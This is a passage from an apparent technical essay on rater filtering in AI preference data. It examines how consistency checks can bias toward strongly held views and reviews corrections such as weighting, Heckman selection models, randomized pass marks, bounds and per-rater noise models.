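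A larger survey that collected written reasons had slightly different results. For *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, Mortimer and Segal (2008) mailed Australians a questionnaire about which life-saving programs the government should fund, and 274 people replied. Each questionnaire had eight ordinary choices and one that included a dominated program, with room to explain each answer. Eight people chose the dominated program. One of them gave "costs less" as the reason, although the program cost more, and another wrote that it "saves more lives", although it would save fewer.

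Eight respondents in Mortimer and Segal's study ticked the wrong box by mistake, not because they had inferred hidden facts, and their written reasons showed what they actually wanted. Mortimer and Segal attributed the errors to lapses of attention that were unlikely to bias the results, and kept all eight respondents. Removing a respondent would have discarded one mistaken answer and up to eight others that the researchers had little reason to doubt.

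None of this evidence concerns AI preference data, but raters who compare chatbot answers also have to fill in missing context. If a prompt asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, the rater usually doesn't know who is asking. A rater may picture a nurse and prefer the direct answer, then picture a teenager a week later and prefer the cautious one. Both judgments are reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues would probably class the change as a constructed preference, which they would address by improving the question, so the two sides nearly agree on cases like this.

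### Inconsistency caused by the task

How often people contradict themselves also depends on the task. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) gave 24 people at an Australian university two kinds of question about funding health care. In one, they chose between two complete programs. In the other, they saw a single program and picked the most and least important of its seven features. When a question was repeated, 22 of the 24 chose the same program again, but only 10 picked the same most and least important features.

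Much of this difference could be chance, because the first task has two possible answers and the second has 42. But a project that removed everyone who failed the repeat would lose two people if it used the first task and 14 people from the same group if it used the second. Twelve of those 14 were consistent when they compared whole programs, so it seems unlikely that they have no real preferences in the second task.

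One participant gave each program a tick for every feature on which it looked better, then chose the program with more ticks. This rule conflicts with the usual statistical model, and similar rules can produce real cycles, but many sensible people decide this way.

Rezaei and Patterson found more inconsistent choices in more complex experiments. Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006), in *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice experiments*, discuss an earlier study in which answers about supermarkets were mostly less stable than answers on two other topics. The supermarket questions gave prices only as high, medium or low, while the questions on the other topics described the options more precisely. If vague or difficult questions cause much of the inconsistency, researchers who remove inconsistent respondents are blaming them for faults in the questionnaire.

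### How a check selects on strength of preference

The case for keeping inconsistent raters holds even when questions are clear and raters have the facts they need. Among raters who all read carefully and have settled values, those who care less about the difference between two options will still answer less consistently, so a consistency check will remove more of them.

Let P(d) be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater picks the preferred answer when the two values differ by d. Now let the rater value A above B and B above C, in equal steps of d. The chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is P(d) × P(d) × (1 − P(2d)). The reverse cycle turns out to be equally likely, which gives

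probability of a cycle = 2 × P(d)² × (1 − P(2d))

With steps of 1, this is 2 × 0.731² × 0.119, or about 13%. With steps of 0.5, it is 2 × 0.622² × 0.269, or about 21%, which is not far below the 25% for someone who answers at random.

Repeated questions have the same property. A rater's two answers match if the rater picks the preferred answer both times or the other answer both times, which happens with probability P(d)² + (1 − P(d))². The table shows both measures for raters who care more or less about a difference, along with their chance of passing a check that requires seven matches on ten repeated comparisons.

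| Gap in value (d) | Picks the preferred answer | Repeats the choice | Passes the check (7 of 10) | Cycles, with steps of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 50% | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 23% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 40% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 70% | 65% | 6% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 99% | 0.4% |

The check hardly distinguishes an attentive rater with a gap of 0.5, who passes 23% of the time, from someone flipping a coin, who passes 17% of the time.

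This matters when people on one side of a question care more than people on the other. Suppose 60% of people favor a cautious answer by 1.5 and 40% favor a blunt one by 0.5. A project gives each rater ten comparisons of this kind twice and keeps those who choose the same answer both times on at least seven. Of 1,000 raters, about 392 of the 600 who favor caution pass, as do about 90 of the 400 who favor bluntness. The share of raters who favor bluntness falls from 40% to about 19%.

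The check also changes the vote on a new pair of the same kind, even though no rater in the example was careless. With everyone included, the cautious answer gets 0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.378, or about 64% of the votes. After the check, it gets 0.813 × 0.818 + 0.187 × 0.378, or about 74%. The Bradley-Terry gap in favor of caution rises from about 0.58 to 1.02. The average of the 1,000 raters' own gaps is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the estimate from everyone is a little low and the estimate after filtering is much too high.

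Even if people who barely care should count for less, they already do without the check. Raters in the second group choose the blunt answer only 62% of the time, so their votes partly cancel out. The check then discounts them a second time.

Inconsistent answers are also useful because a random utility model uses them to estimate how strong a preference is. If every rater picked A over B every time, a slight preference would look the same as an overwhelming one in a Bradley-Terry model, and the estimated gap between A and B would grow without limit. If raters pick A in seven comparisons out of ten, the estimated gap is about 0.85. A developer who removes raters for changing their answers therefore makes the remaining preferences look stronger than the public's.

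The example depends on one group caring more than the other. If both had a gap of 1.5, the check would remove about a third of each and leave the 60–40 split unchanged. The example shows that a consistency check can select on values, but whether it does so in a given dataset is an empirical question.

### Comparing the damage from random clicking

Keeping everyone also means keeping people who click at random, which pulls the vote toward an even split. In the same example, if random clickers make up 10% of the raters, the vote for caution falls from 64% to 63% with everyone kept. With the consistency check, it rises to 73%, because the check removes most of the people who mildly favor bluntness as well as most of the clickers. Keeping everyone gives the more accurate vote in this example until clickers make up about 37% of the raters. If the two groups cared equally, the check would be more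 accurate with any number of clickers, so the better choice depends heavily on how strongly each group cares, which developers rarely measure.

Rezaei and Patterson built a test for choices that conflict with each other. For example, a person accepts an option that is one level better on the first feature and two levels worse on the second, but later rejects an option that is two levels better on the first and only one level worse on the second. These choices conflict because the rejected option was better on both features than the accepted one. Such conflicts were common in the three experiments they examined and affected the estimates of how much people cared about each feature. Excluding the inconsistent responses significantly improved the fit of the models, but better fit doesn't settle whether inconsistent raters should be removed.

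This is the strongest result in this literature in favor of filtering, but a filter can improve the fit while making the estimates worse. In the two-group example, always predicting "cautious" would be right 64% of the time before the check and 74% after it. The choices become easier to predict because the check removes raters with weak or opposing preferences, but the filtered data then reflect what the 1,000 raters want less accurately.

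Hougaard and colleagues similarly argue that a person who picks each of two options about half the time may see them as nearly equal, or may have a non-attitude and be answering arbitrarily. The choices look the same in both cases. The researchers suggest adding a "comparison meaningless" response, separate from "indifferent", because a careful person can compare two options and find them equally good.

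They do think researchers can test for cycles, provided they use only decisive comparisons. Researchers must repeat each of the three comparisons until a statistical test shows that the person favors one side, and only then look for a cycle. At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test needs at least six identical answers in a row for each comparison, so examining one triple takes at least 18 answers. A single observed cycle or changed answer is far too little to identify a person as irrational. Yet Pearce and colleagues describe a study in India that excluded seven respondents for answering the identical first and last questions differently. According to the table above, a careful person with a gap of 1.5 would fail such a test 30% of the time.

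### Checks that use only easy items

The natural response is to check consistency only on easy items, where one answer is so much better that any attentive person will choose it every time. Arithmetically, this works. When the gap is 3, about 99% of attentive raters pass the seven-out-of-ten check, compared with 17% of people who answer at random. If everyone has a large gap on the check items, mild opinions on contested questions no longer affect who passes.

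However, an item that is easy for most raters can be hard for others, because difficulty depends on how large a gap each rater sees between the two options. If 95% of people have a gap of 3 on some item and the other 5% have a gap of 0.5, a pilot study will make the item look easy, and the check will remove about three-quarters of the minority. A check that also requires the "right" answer will even remove people who firmly and consistently prefer the other option. The designers of the bowel screening survey could reasonably have thought that everybody prefers a cheaper test, other things being equal, but some respondents thought the tests differed in other ways.

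Experts can fail easy items too. One study that Pearce and colleagues reviewed, by Ivanova and colleagues, covered treatments for soft tissue sarcoma, a type of cancer. It included a choice in which the researchers considered one treatment unambiguously better. Of the 78 patients, 76 chose it, but 46 of the 206 oncologists did not. Those oncologists may have been rushing, or they may have drawn on clinical knowledge that the question left out. Only the first explanation would justify removing them, and the test result alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

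In another study from the same review, Hol and colleagues used a dominance test to exclude people who did not understand a questionnaire about colorectal cancer screening. Among people who had already been screened, 91% passed, compared with 82% of those who had never been screened. Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference, but excluding those who failed still shifted the sample toward people who had been screened, who may want different things from a screening program.

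Researchers who estimate how much the public values different states of health also have to decide what counts as an error. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* describes the English data for EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that rates health on five dimensions with five levels each. Respondents valued states of health by saying how much of their life they would trade for better health. The researchers removed 84 people whose answers they judged implausible, leaving 912. Of the 84, 61 had valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw, which is hard to explain except as confusion or a refusal to trade. The other 23 had given all ten states the same value. Someone who thinks it is wrong to give up any part of a life for better health would answer the same way, so the rule removes them along with people who weren't paying attention.

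*Whose View of Safety?* used manual review, so it could keep a rater who sincerely objected to a supposedly harmless image and explained why. An automatic rule would have removed that rater.

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built machine learning datasets with fairness in mind. One described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was "not perfect English". The example illustrates how a quality standard can reflect a view of whose usage is normal, but it concerns filters for text and is not evidence that rater filters remove speakers of those dialects. Another interviewee warned that majority voting among raters can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Zhao and colleagues add that reviewers of dataset papers may still ask for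 agreement statistics and treat low agreement as a sign of poor data, which gives researchers a reason to filter even when they want to record disagreement.

Some check items avoid most of these problems. Hardly anyone sincerely prefers garbled characters to a fluent answer, and an instruction to enter a score between 40 and 60 involves no preference at all. People who want to keep inconsistent raters can accept such checks. They object to removing a rater who passes them but wavers between two fluent answers, because a check for wavering measures how much the rater cares which answer is chosen.

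## The case for removing raters and correcting the result statistically

Another option is to remove inconsistent raters and then correct the estimates for their absence. Economists and survey researchers have developed several corrections for samples that lack certain people, such as wage data that cover only people with jobs. Each correction relies on an assumption about the missing people, so its value for preference data depends on whether that assumption is plausible for the removed raters.

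An exact formula gives the size of the error. Let Y be a rater's judgment, for example 1 for choosing a cautious answer and 0 for choosing a blunt one. Let S be 1 if the rater passes the quality filter and 0 if not. Then

average of Y among those kept − average of Y among everyone = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

Here P(S = 1) is the share of raters kept, and Cov(Y, S) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the judgment and passing go together. The covariance equals the average of Y × S minus the product of the averages of Y and S. The average of Y × S is the share kept times the average of Y among those kept, and rearranging gives the formula. The bias also equals the share of raters removed times the difference in average Y between the raters kept and those removed.

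In the earlier example of raters who care strongly about caution and raters who mildly prefer bluntness, the consistency check keeps 48% of the raters. About 74% of those kept choose caution on a new pair, compared with 55% of those removed. The bias is therefore 0.52 × 18, or about 9 percentage points.

Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the bias, because the number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. The bias is zero only if passing the filter is uncorrelated with the judgment, and it is small if the filter removes few people.

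### Missing answers and distrusted answers

Statistical correction depends heavily on whether the removed raters' answers still exist. The candidates OpenAI rejected for InstructGPT left no judgments in the dataset, so researchers can only assume how they would have answered. In DICES-350, the removed answers were kept, but the researchers don't trust them.

When the removed raters' ratings have been kept, an analyst can find the covariance without a statistical model by comparing the raters who passed with those who failed. If the two groups' averages match, removal leaves the overall average unchanged. If they differ, the analyst still has to work out whether the gap comes from different opinions or careless ratings. In the two-group example, the removed raters voted for caution 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips, even though they all read the answers and had settled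 preferences.

With distrusted answers, the error of a filtered average has two parts:

error = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1) + average mistake among those kept

Y is now the rater's real judgment, and a mistake is the recorded answer minus the real one.

Li and Alvarez's comparison of survey answers with voting records allows a rough estimate of both parts. In the June 2018 primary, actual turnout was 8 points lower among the 15% of respondents who failed the grid check than among those who passed. Dropping those who failed therefore raised the sample's true turnout by about 0.15 × 8, or 1.2 points. Reported turnout rose by only 0.4 points, so removing false reports must have offset about 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.2 points of bias that the filter added.

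### Weighting by recorded traits

The simplest correction is inverse-probability weighting. The project records traits such as age and education for everyone who takes the check, including those who fail. It then uses those traits to estimate each person's probability of passing, and weights each rater who passed by one divided by that probability.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 raters are older and 500 are younger. Caution is preferred by 70% of the older raters and 40% of the younger ones, so it gets 55% of the vote. If 80% of the older raters and 50% of the younger ones pass the check, caution gets 58.5% of the vote among the 650 who remain. Weighting the 400 remaining older raters by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the 250 younger ones by 1/0.5 = 2 makes each group count as 500 raters again, which returns the vote to 55%.

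This works only if, among people of the same age, passing is unrelated to the judgment. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, state the general condition, called missing at random. Among people with the same recorded traits, whether an outcome is observed must not depend on the outcome. Every kind of person must also have some chance of passing. If that chance is 2% for one kind of person, each of them who passes represents 50 people, and a few answers can change the estimate greatly.

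The two-group example violates the first condition, because whether raters pass the check depends on how much they care, which projects seldom record. If both groups have the same mix of ages, weighting by age changes nothing and the vote stays at 74%. A project could do better by asking raters how strongly they prefer the answer they chose, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, and adding the reply to the traits used for weighting. But people who click at random will answer that question at random too.

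Inverse-probability weighting can at best recover the views of the people the project recruited, who may not resemble the public. Poststratification is meant to estimate the public's views. It groups raters by traits and weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. It requires no data on the removed raters, but it does require reliable population figures for the traits used.

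*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts poststratification to training data by copying labels. In its example, each item has six labels from type A raters and three from type B raters, while the population is half A and half B. Dividing each type's population share by its share of the labels gives weights of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method keeps one copy of each A label and two of each B label.

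They tested this on simulated judgments of offensive and hateful tweets, rather than on preference data. They used 12 real labels for each of 3,000 tweets to simulate two types of rater. Type B raters were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than the original raters to object to a tweet, and type A raters were less likely by the same amount. They then trained a small language model on balanced, unbalanced and corrected sets of labels.

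For offensive language, models trained on unbalanced labels gave worse estimates of the share of people who would object, and the error grew as the difference between the two types of raters increased. Training on corrected labels gave estimates about as good as training on balanced labels. Accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. For hate speech, which made up only 17% of the labels, the correction did not help overall, though it seemed to help on ambiguous tweets.

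The simulation favors the correction, because a rater's type was the only source of systematic disagreement and the correction used that type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge this and note that weighting reduces bias only when it uses traits that are correlated with the judgments. Copying labels also adds no information. If six labels are counted once and three are counted twice, the total is 12, but their average is only as precise as the average of 12²/(6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8 equally weighted labels.

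For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talk with pairs of AI models and choose the better one. They fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties and adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

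The share of ties also rose with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over. If older people more often see little difference between two answers, a consistency check would remove them more often, and weighting by age would correct part of the resulting bias. This study can't test that because it removed so few people. Petrova and colleagues excluded only those who received three automated warnings for low effort, less than 1.6% of the sample. According to the bias formula, removing that few people can't change any vote share by more than 1.6 points.

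### Heckman's selection model

Weighting fails under selection on unobservables, where passing depends on traits that nobody recorded. The economist James Heckman published a method for this case in 1979. It uses one equation for who gets into the sample and another for the outcome, and it lets the unrecorded influences on the two be correlated. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set it out step by step. Applied to raters, the equations are

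selection: S = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

outcome: Y = xβ + ε, observed only if S = 1

The recorded variables in w affect passing and those in x affect the judgment, with γ and β giving the sizes of their effects. Everything unrecorded is in u and ε. The model assumes u and ε have a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ and standard deviations of 1 and σ, respectively. If people with strong feelings about harm answer more consistently and also give higher harm scores, ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, there is no selection on unobservables to correct.

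Under these assumptions, the average judgment among the raters who pass is

xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(wγ) / Φ(wγ)

Φ(wγ) is the probability of passing, and φ(wγ) is the height of the bell curve at the same point. Dividing φ(wγ) by Φ(wγ) gives λ, the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero for a rater almost certain to pass, about 0.8 for one with an even chance and about 1.75 for one with a 10% chance. A rater who passed despite a low chance of doing so must have more unusual unrecorded traits, so the correction is larger.

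The analyst first uses every rater, including those who failed, to estimate how w affects passing, and computes λ for each rater who passed. The analyst then regresses the passing raters' judgments on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β is no longer biased by the selection. xβ alone then gives the expected judgment for any rater, including those who failed.

For a choice between two answers, adding λ to the model is only an approximation. The version for yes-or-no outcomes, often called Heckprobit, sets Y = 1 if xβ + ε > 0, gives ε a standard deviation of 1, and estimates both equations at once. It looks for the values of β, γ and ρ that make the observed results most likely, using these probabilities:

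| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The rater failed | 1 − Φ(wγ) |
| The rater passed and chose caution | Φ₂(xβ, wγ; ρ) |
| The rater passed and chose bluntness | Φ₂(−xβ, wγ; −ρ) |

Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b, respectively. The corrected vote for caution is the average of Φ(xβ) over all raters. If xβ is the difference in value between the two answers, the outcome equation is nearly the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

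Both versions need an instrument, a variable that affects whether someone passes but doesn't directly affect the judgment. Without one, w and x contain the same traits, and λ is nearly linear in them over a wide range. The regression then can't separate the effect of a rater's age on scores from the effect of selection. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which ordinary regression on the selected data did better than Heckman-style corrections without a valid instrument.

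Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared weighting with Heckman's method in a simulation without human raters. Selection depended strongly on the unrecorded part of the outcome (ρ = 0.9). Howe measured how often intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so in the regions where selection had removed most of the data. The rate was 64.4% without correction, 43.1% with weighting, and 88.9% with Heckman's two-step method. Weighting did worse than no correction even though Howe used the exact probabilities of selection. It gave the most influence to the data points that had been least likely to be selected, and these were the least typical.

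That result depended on an instrument. In a second simulation without one, the two-step method's intervals contained the true value only 40.3% of the time. Estimating the two equations together raised this to 84.7%, but only because the intervals were very wide, and the central estimate was still far off. Howe also generated the data from the joint normal model that the method assumes. Real raters will fit that model less well, so coverage will probably be lower than 88.9% in practice.

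### Randomized checks as instruments

Howe suggests that the annotator, site or batch behind each data point could serve as an instrument. An annotator's identity won't work for preference data, because annotators differ in their preferences as well as in their chance of passing the check. A project can instead create an instrument by randomly varying some feature of the check, which makes the variation unrelated to annotators' existing opinions.

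The pass mark is probably the best feature to vary, because raters never see it. Suppose a project randomly assigns half the raters in the two-group example a pass mark of seven matches on ten repeated comparisons, and the other half a pass mark of five. About 48% pass the strict check, and 73.5% of them choose caution on a new pair. About 85% pass the lenient check, and 67.4% of them choose caution. Because the pass marks were assigned at random, a gap this large in a big enough sample would be good evidence that the check selects raters by opinion.

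Heckman's formula can be used to estimate what the vote would be if every rater passed the check. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is 0.83 at the strict pass rate and 0.27 at the lenient one. The vote rises by 6.1 points as λ rises by 0.55, or about 11 points per unit of λ. Extending this line to λ = 0, where everyone passes, gives 67.4 − 11 × 0.27, or about 64%, which matches the true vote among all 1,000 raters. The match is partly luck, because the raters come in two types instead of following a bell curve, and a straight line is only an approximation for yes-or-no choices. Drawing the line also requires at least two pass marks.

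A random pass mark is most useful when a project screens people before they start labeling. If everyone labels first, the project has the answers of those who fail anyway.

The layout of a check is another candidate. The polling company YouGov asked people to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" in a question about politics, and randomly varied whether a line break separated the instruction from the question. Without the line break, the pass rate was about 7 points higher. In an analysis it had not planned in advance, YouGov found that the line break mattered more on small screens, where people may have had to scroll to see the whole text.

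A line break in one question is unlikely to change which chatbot answer someone prefers, so layout is plausibly a valid instrument, but it is a weak one. If layout raised the pass rate from 73% to 80%, λ would change by only 0.10, and the analyst would have to extend the line more than three times that distance to reach λ = 0. With 1,000 raters per layout and one vote each, the corrected vote would have a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the bias in the two-group example. Using the pass marks of five and seven instead would give a standard error below 3 points.

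Layout also mainly affects people on phones, who according to YouGov tend to be younger, poorer or less educated than people on computers. An analyst who used layout to correct everyone's answers would assume that the check selects people in the same way on both devices.

YouGov also randomly placed the check either about 30 seconds or about five and a half minutes into the survey. The pass rate was about 7 points higher for the later check, the opposite of what YouGov expected. Placement is a doubtful instrument because an early check may make people more careful, or more suspicious, in the judgments that follow. A difficult check may also tire or annoy them, so a project that randomizes difficulty or layout should put the check after the last judgment.

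When staff decide by hand whom to remove, as in DICES-350, a project could assign suspected raters to reviewers at random and use each reviewer's strictness as the instrument. This would fail if some reviewers were strict only with opinions they found strange. Circumstances that nobody randomized, such as the time of day, are harder to defend as instruments, because people who rate answers at three in the morning may fail more checks and also hold different views.

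Filtering causes a related problem when a project runs an experiment on its raters. Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson showed in 2019 that researchers can seriously bias an experiment by dropping people who fail a manipulation check, which tests whether they understood or noticed what the experiment varied. Suppose a developer randomly gives half the raters long answers and half short ones, then drops everyone who fails a question about what they read. More people will probably fail after long answers, so the two remaining groups are no longer comparable. Testing attention before the random assignment avoids this.

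### Selection models in machine learning

Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) applied Heckman's method to search engines in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, because users can click only on the results displayed. They modeled whether each result was displayed, then added the inverse Mills ratio to a linear model of clicks. They quote Heckman's remark that selection decisions by analysts "operate in much the same fashion as self selection". This similarity is also the reason to think the method could work for quality filters.

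Their test used simulated clicks on real search data. The method did better than inverse-probability weighting when users paid attention to the whole list, but on the smaller of two datasets it did worse when users strongly favored the top results. When the researchers raised the share of clicks on irrelevant results from 0 to 30%, its performance held roughly steady while the other methods got worse. They did not use a separate instrument, so the correction relied on the shape of the inverse Mills ratio. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) later combined Heckman's method with fairness constraints, for problems such as predicting college achievement from data on admitted students only.

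The closest work on reward models concerns ordinary users rather than paid raters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, wanted to learn from actions such as copying an answer. A user who copies an answer presumably likes it, but a user who doesn't may dislike it or may have no reason to copy it. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates both the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that the user would act on it.

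The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings, after hiding some of the positive ones. On one safety dataset, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55% when every hidden rating was treated as negative. On another dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%, and plain inverse-probability weighting did worse than both, at 6%. The method has a weakness similar to that of Heckman's model without an instrument. The data show only how often users both like an answer and act on it, so separating the probability of liking from the probability of acting depends on the form of the model. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it estimates both probabilities correctly.

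Nobody appears to have published a Heckman correction of preference data that went through a quality filter. One obstacle is that the correction's first step requires a record of every rater who failed the filter, including their traits, and few projects release one. That step doesn't use the failed raters' answers, so a project could publish the record without asking anyone to trust those answers.

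Real filters also combine several checks, and raters may fail them for different reasons. A rater who fails a speed check may be indifferent, while one who fails an agreement test may have strong and unusual views. A single selection equation would average over these two kinds of rater. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) develops methods for data with several selection rules, but a project would probably need a separate instrument for each check.

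### Bounds on what the removed raters would have said

An analyst without a credible instrument can still report the full range of answers consistent with the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews this approach, which the economist Charles Manski developed. The analyst starts with the range implied by the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows it.

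In the two-group example, the check removes 518 of the 1,000 raters, and about 355 of those who pass choose caution. Caution's share of the vote would be about 36% if none of the removed raters chose it and about 87% if all of them did. The true figure of 64% lies inside this range, but the range is too wide to show whether most people prefer caution. Its width always equals the share of raters removed. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide.

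These bounds are more useful when a filter removes few raters. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 people from PluriHarms, so even if nothing were known about those eight, the average harm score of all 108 would lie within a range 7.4 points wide on the 100-point scale. An extra assumption can also narrow the bounds. If the removed raters in the two-group example were no more likely to favor caution than those kept, the upper bound would fall from 87% to 74%.

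An analyst can also calculate how many raters a filter can remove before a conclusion might fail. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) calls this limit the breakdown point. Here, 74% of the kept raters chose caution. The claim that most people prefer caution would hold even if every removed rater disagreed, as long as the filter removed less than about 32% of raters, but it removed 52%.

Comparisons between two models are more fragile. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives bounds for the difference between two groups with yes-or-no outcomes, and the width of these bounds is the sum of the two shares of unusable answers. Suppose 10% of the ratings for each model are unusable, and the usable ratings show 70% approval for model A and 60% for model B. The difference in approval among all raters could be from −1 to 19 points, so the data don't quite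 establish that A is better.

Bjelac and colleagues offer a compromise between assuming that unrecorded traits don't matter and assuming the worst. They show that the bias from an unrecorded trait can't exceed the product of three numbers. One is a scale factor calculated from the data. The analyst has to guess the other two, which measure how strongly the trait affects the outcome and how strongly it affects selection. Recorded traits help with these guesses. For preference data, an analyst could leave age out of the model, see how much the estimate changes, and consider whether any unrecorded trait is likely to matter more than age.

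Different bounds apply when the answers exist but some are suspect. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed how to bound an average without deciding which answers are bad. The analyst only has to set a limit, c, on the share of bad answers. If q is the share of all answers that favor caution, the share among the good answers lies between (q − c)/(1 − c), where every bad answer favored caution, and q/(1 − c), where none did. With q = 64% and c = 10%, the range is 54/90 to 64/90, or about 60% to 71%.

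This range describes the raters who answered properly. It also describes all raters if the careless ones hold the same mix of opinions as the rest, which is the contaminated case in the title. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) explains that in the corrupted case, the errors may be correlated with the true answers. The careless raters' real opinions are then unknown, so the share of all raters who prefer caution could be anywhere from 54% to 74%.

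These bounds can show when a filter removes too much. In the two-group example, the consistency check produced a vote of about 74%, above the 71% limit for people who answered properly. If no more than 10% of the answers are bad, removing bad answers can't explain that result, so the check must also have removed sincere votes that favored bluntness. For 74% to be the true vote among sincere raters, about 40% of all raters would have to be choosing at random, assuming the rest were sincere.

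## The case for modeling the inconsistency

A project can also keep every rater and estimate each one's inconsistency along with the preferences. Less consistent raters then have less influence on the result. Some researchers argue that certain inconsistencies, especially cycles, can be part of what people want, in which case a model should be able to represent them.

### A noise level for each rater

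The simplest version adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. If b is the rater's precision, the inverse of the noise level, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

When the values of two answers differ by 2, a rater with b = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, a rater with b = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and a rater with b = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several RLHF methods built on this formula. They object that it assumes a rater is equally precise on every topic, though a person may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) avoids this by letting precision depend on both the rater and the context.

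In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating a confusion matrix for each rater. This table lists the probabilities that the rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. Their algorithm alternates between inferring the true labels from these tables and updating the tables from the inferred labels. MACE is a simpler model of the same kind.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds an error rate for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a rater follows the shared values with probability η and otherwise judges in reverse. A rater with η = 0.8 therefore picks the better answer at most 80% of the time, even when the comparison is obvious. In the precision model, any rater with a positive b gets comparisons right when they are obvious enough, so Crowd-BT better describes people who sometimes misclick, while the precision model better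 describes people who struggle with close calls.

Economists use mixed logit models, which let values differ from person to person, and some versions let precision differ too. Precision can also depend on the question. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) examines travel surveys, where one route is sometimes better than another in every respect. It describes a Danish survey that included one such question among nine and discarded all the answers of anyone who chose the worse route. The paper's own model instead lets precision vary with how clearly one option dominates. On simulated and real route choices, this accounted for the difference in precision without removing the questions with obvious answers.

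### Weak preferences and noisy answers

Precision and the gap in value appear in the formula only as a product, b(uA − uB). A rater with precision 1 and a gap of 1 picks the preferred answer 73% of the time, and so does a rater with precision 0.5 and a gap of 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from simulated preferences in which doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in quality. Either change would reduce 90% accuracy on a comparison to 75%. Repeating the questions doesn't distinguish the two raters, because both would repeat their choice 61% of the time.

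If all raters share the same values, an analyst can at least compare their precision. A rater whose log-odds are twice as large as another's on every pair has twice the precision. The analyst still has to fix the unit of measurement, because doubling every precision and halving every value would not change any prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models precision as a function of the rater's traits, such as age, plus a term that the analyst sets in advance to fix the unit.

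The fixed term can't show whether older raters, for example, are noisier or care less, because the model assumes everyone has the same values. The model also allows negative precision, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. On a question of values, a sincere rater with the opposite preference would also get a negative precision.

Separating noise from indifference takes other evidence, such as anchor items, which are comparisons where everyone can be assumed to see the same gap. One example is a fluent answer against the same answer with several typos. Suppose that gap is 3. A rater who picks the fluent answer 95% of the time has a precision of 1, and one who picks it 82% of the time has a precision of 0.5. If the second rater then prefers a cautious answer to a blunt one 68% of the time, the log-odds are 0.75 and the estimated gap is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.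 The assumption can fail, just as an easy check item can turn out to be hard for some people. The rater's preferences then stay in the data at the wrong scale, instead of being deleted as they would be after a failed check.

Another approach is to use response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a decision as a drift toward one option or the other, with a faster drift when the preference is stronger. It combines choices and response times to derive an unbiased estimate of the average preference across anonymous raters whose preferences differ. The method depends on people deciding this way, and a quick click made without reading can look like a strong preference.

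### How a noise model can act as a filter

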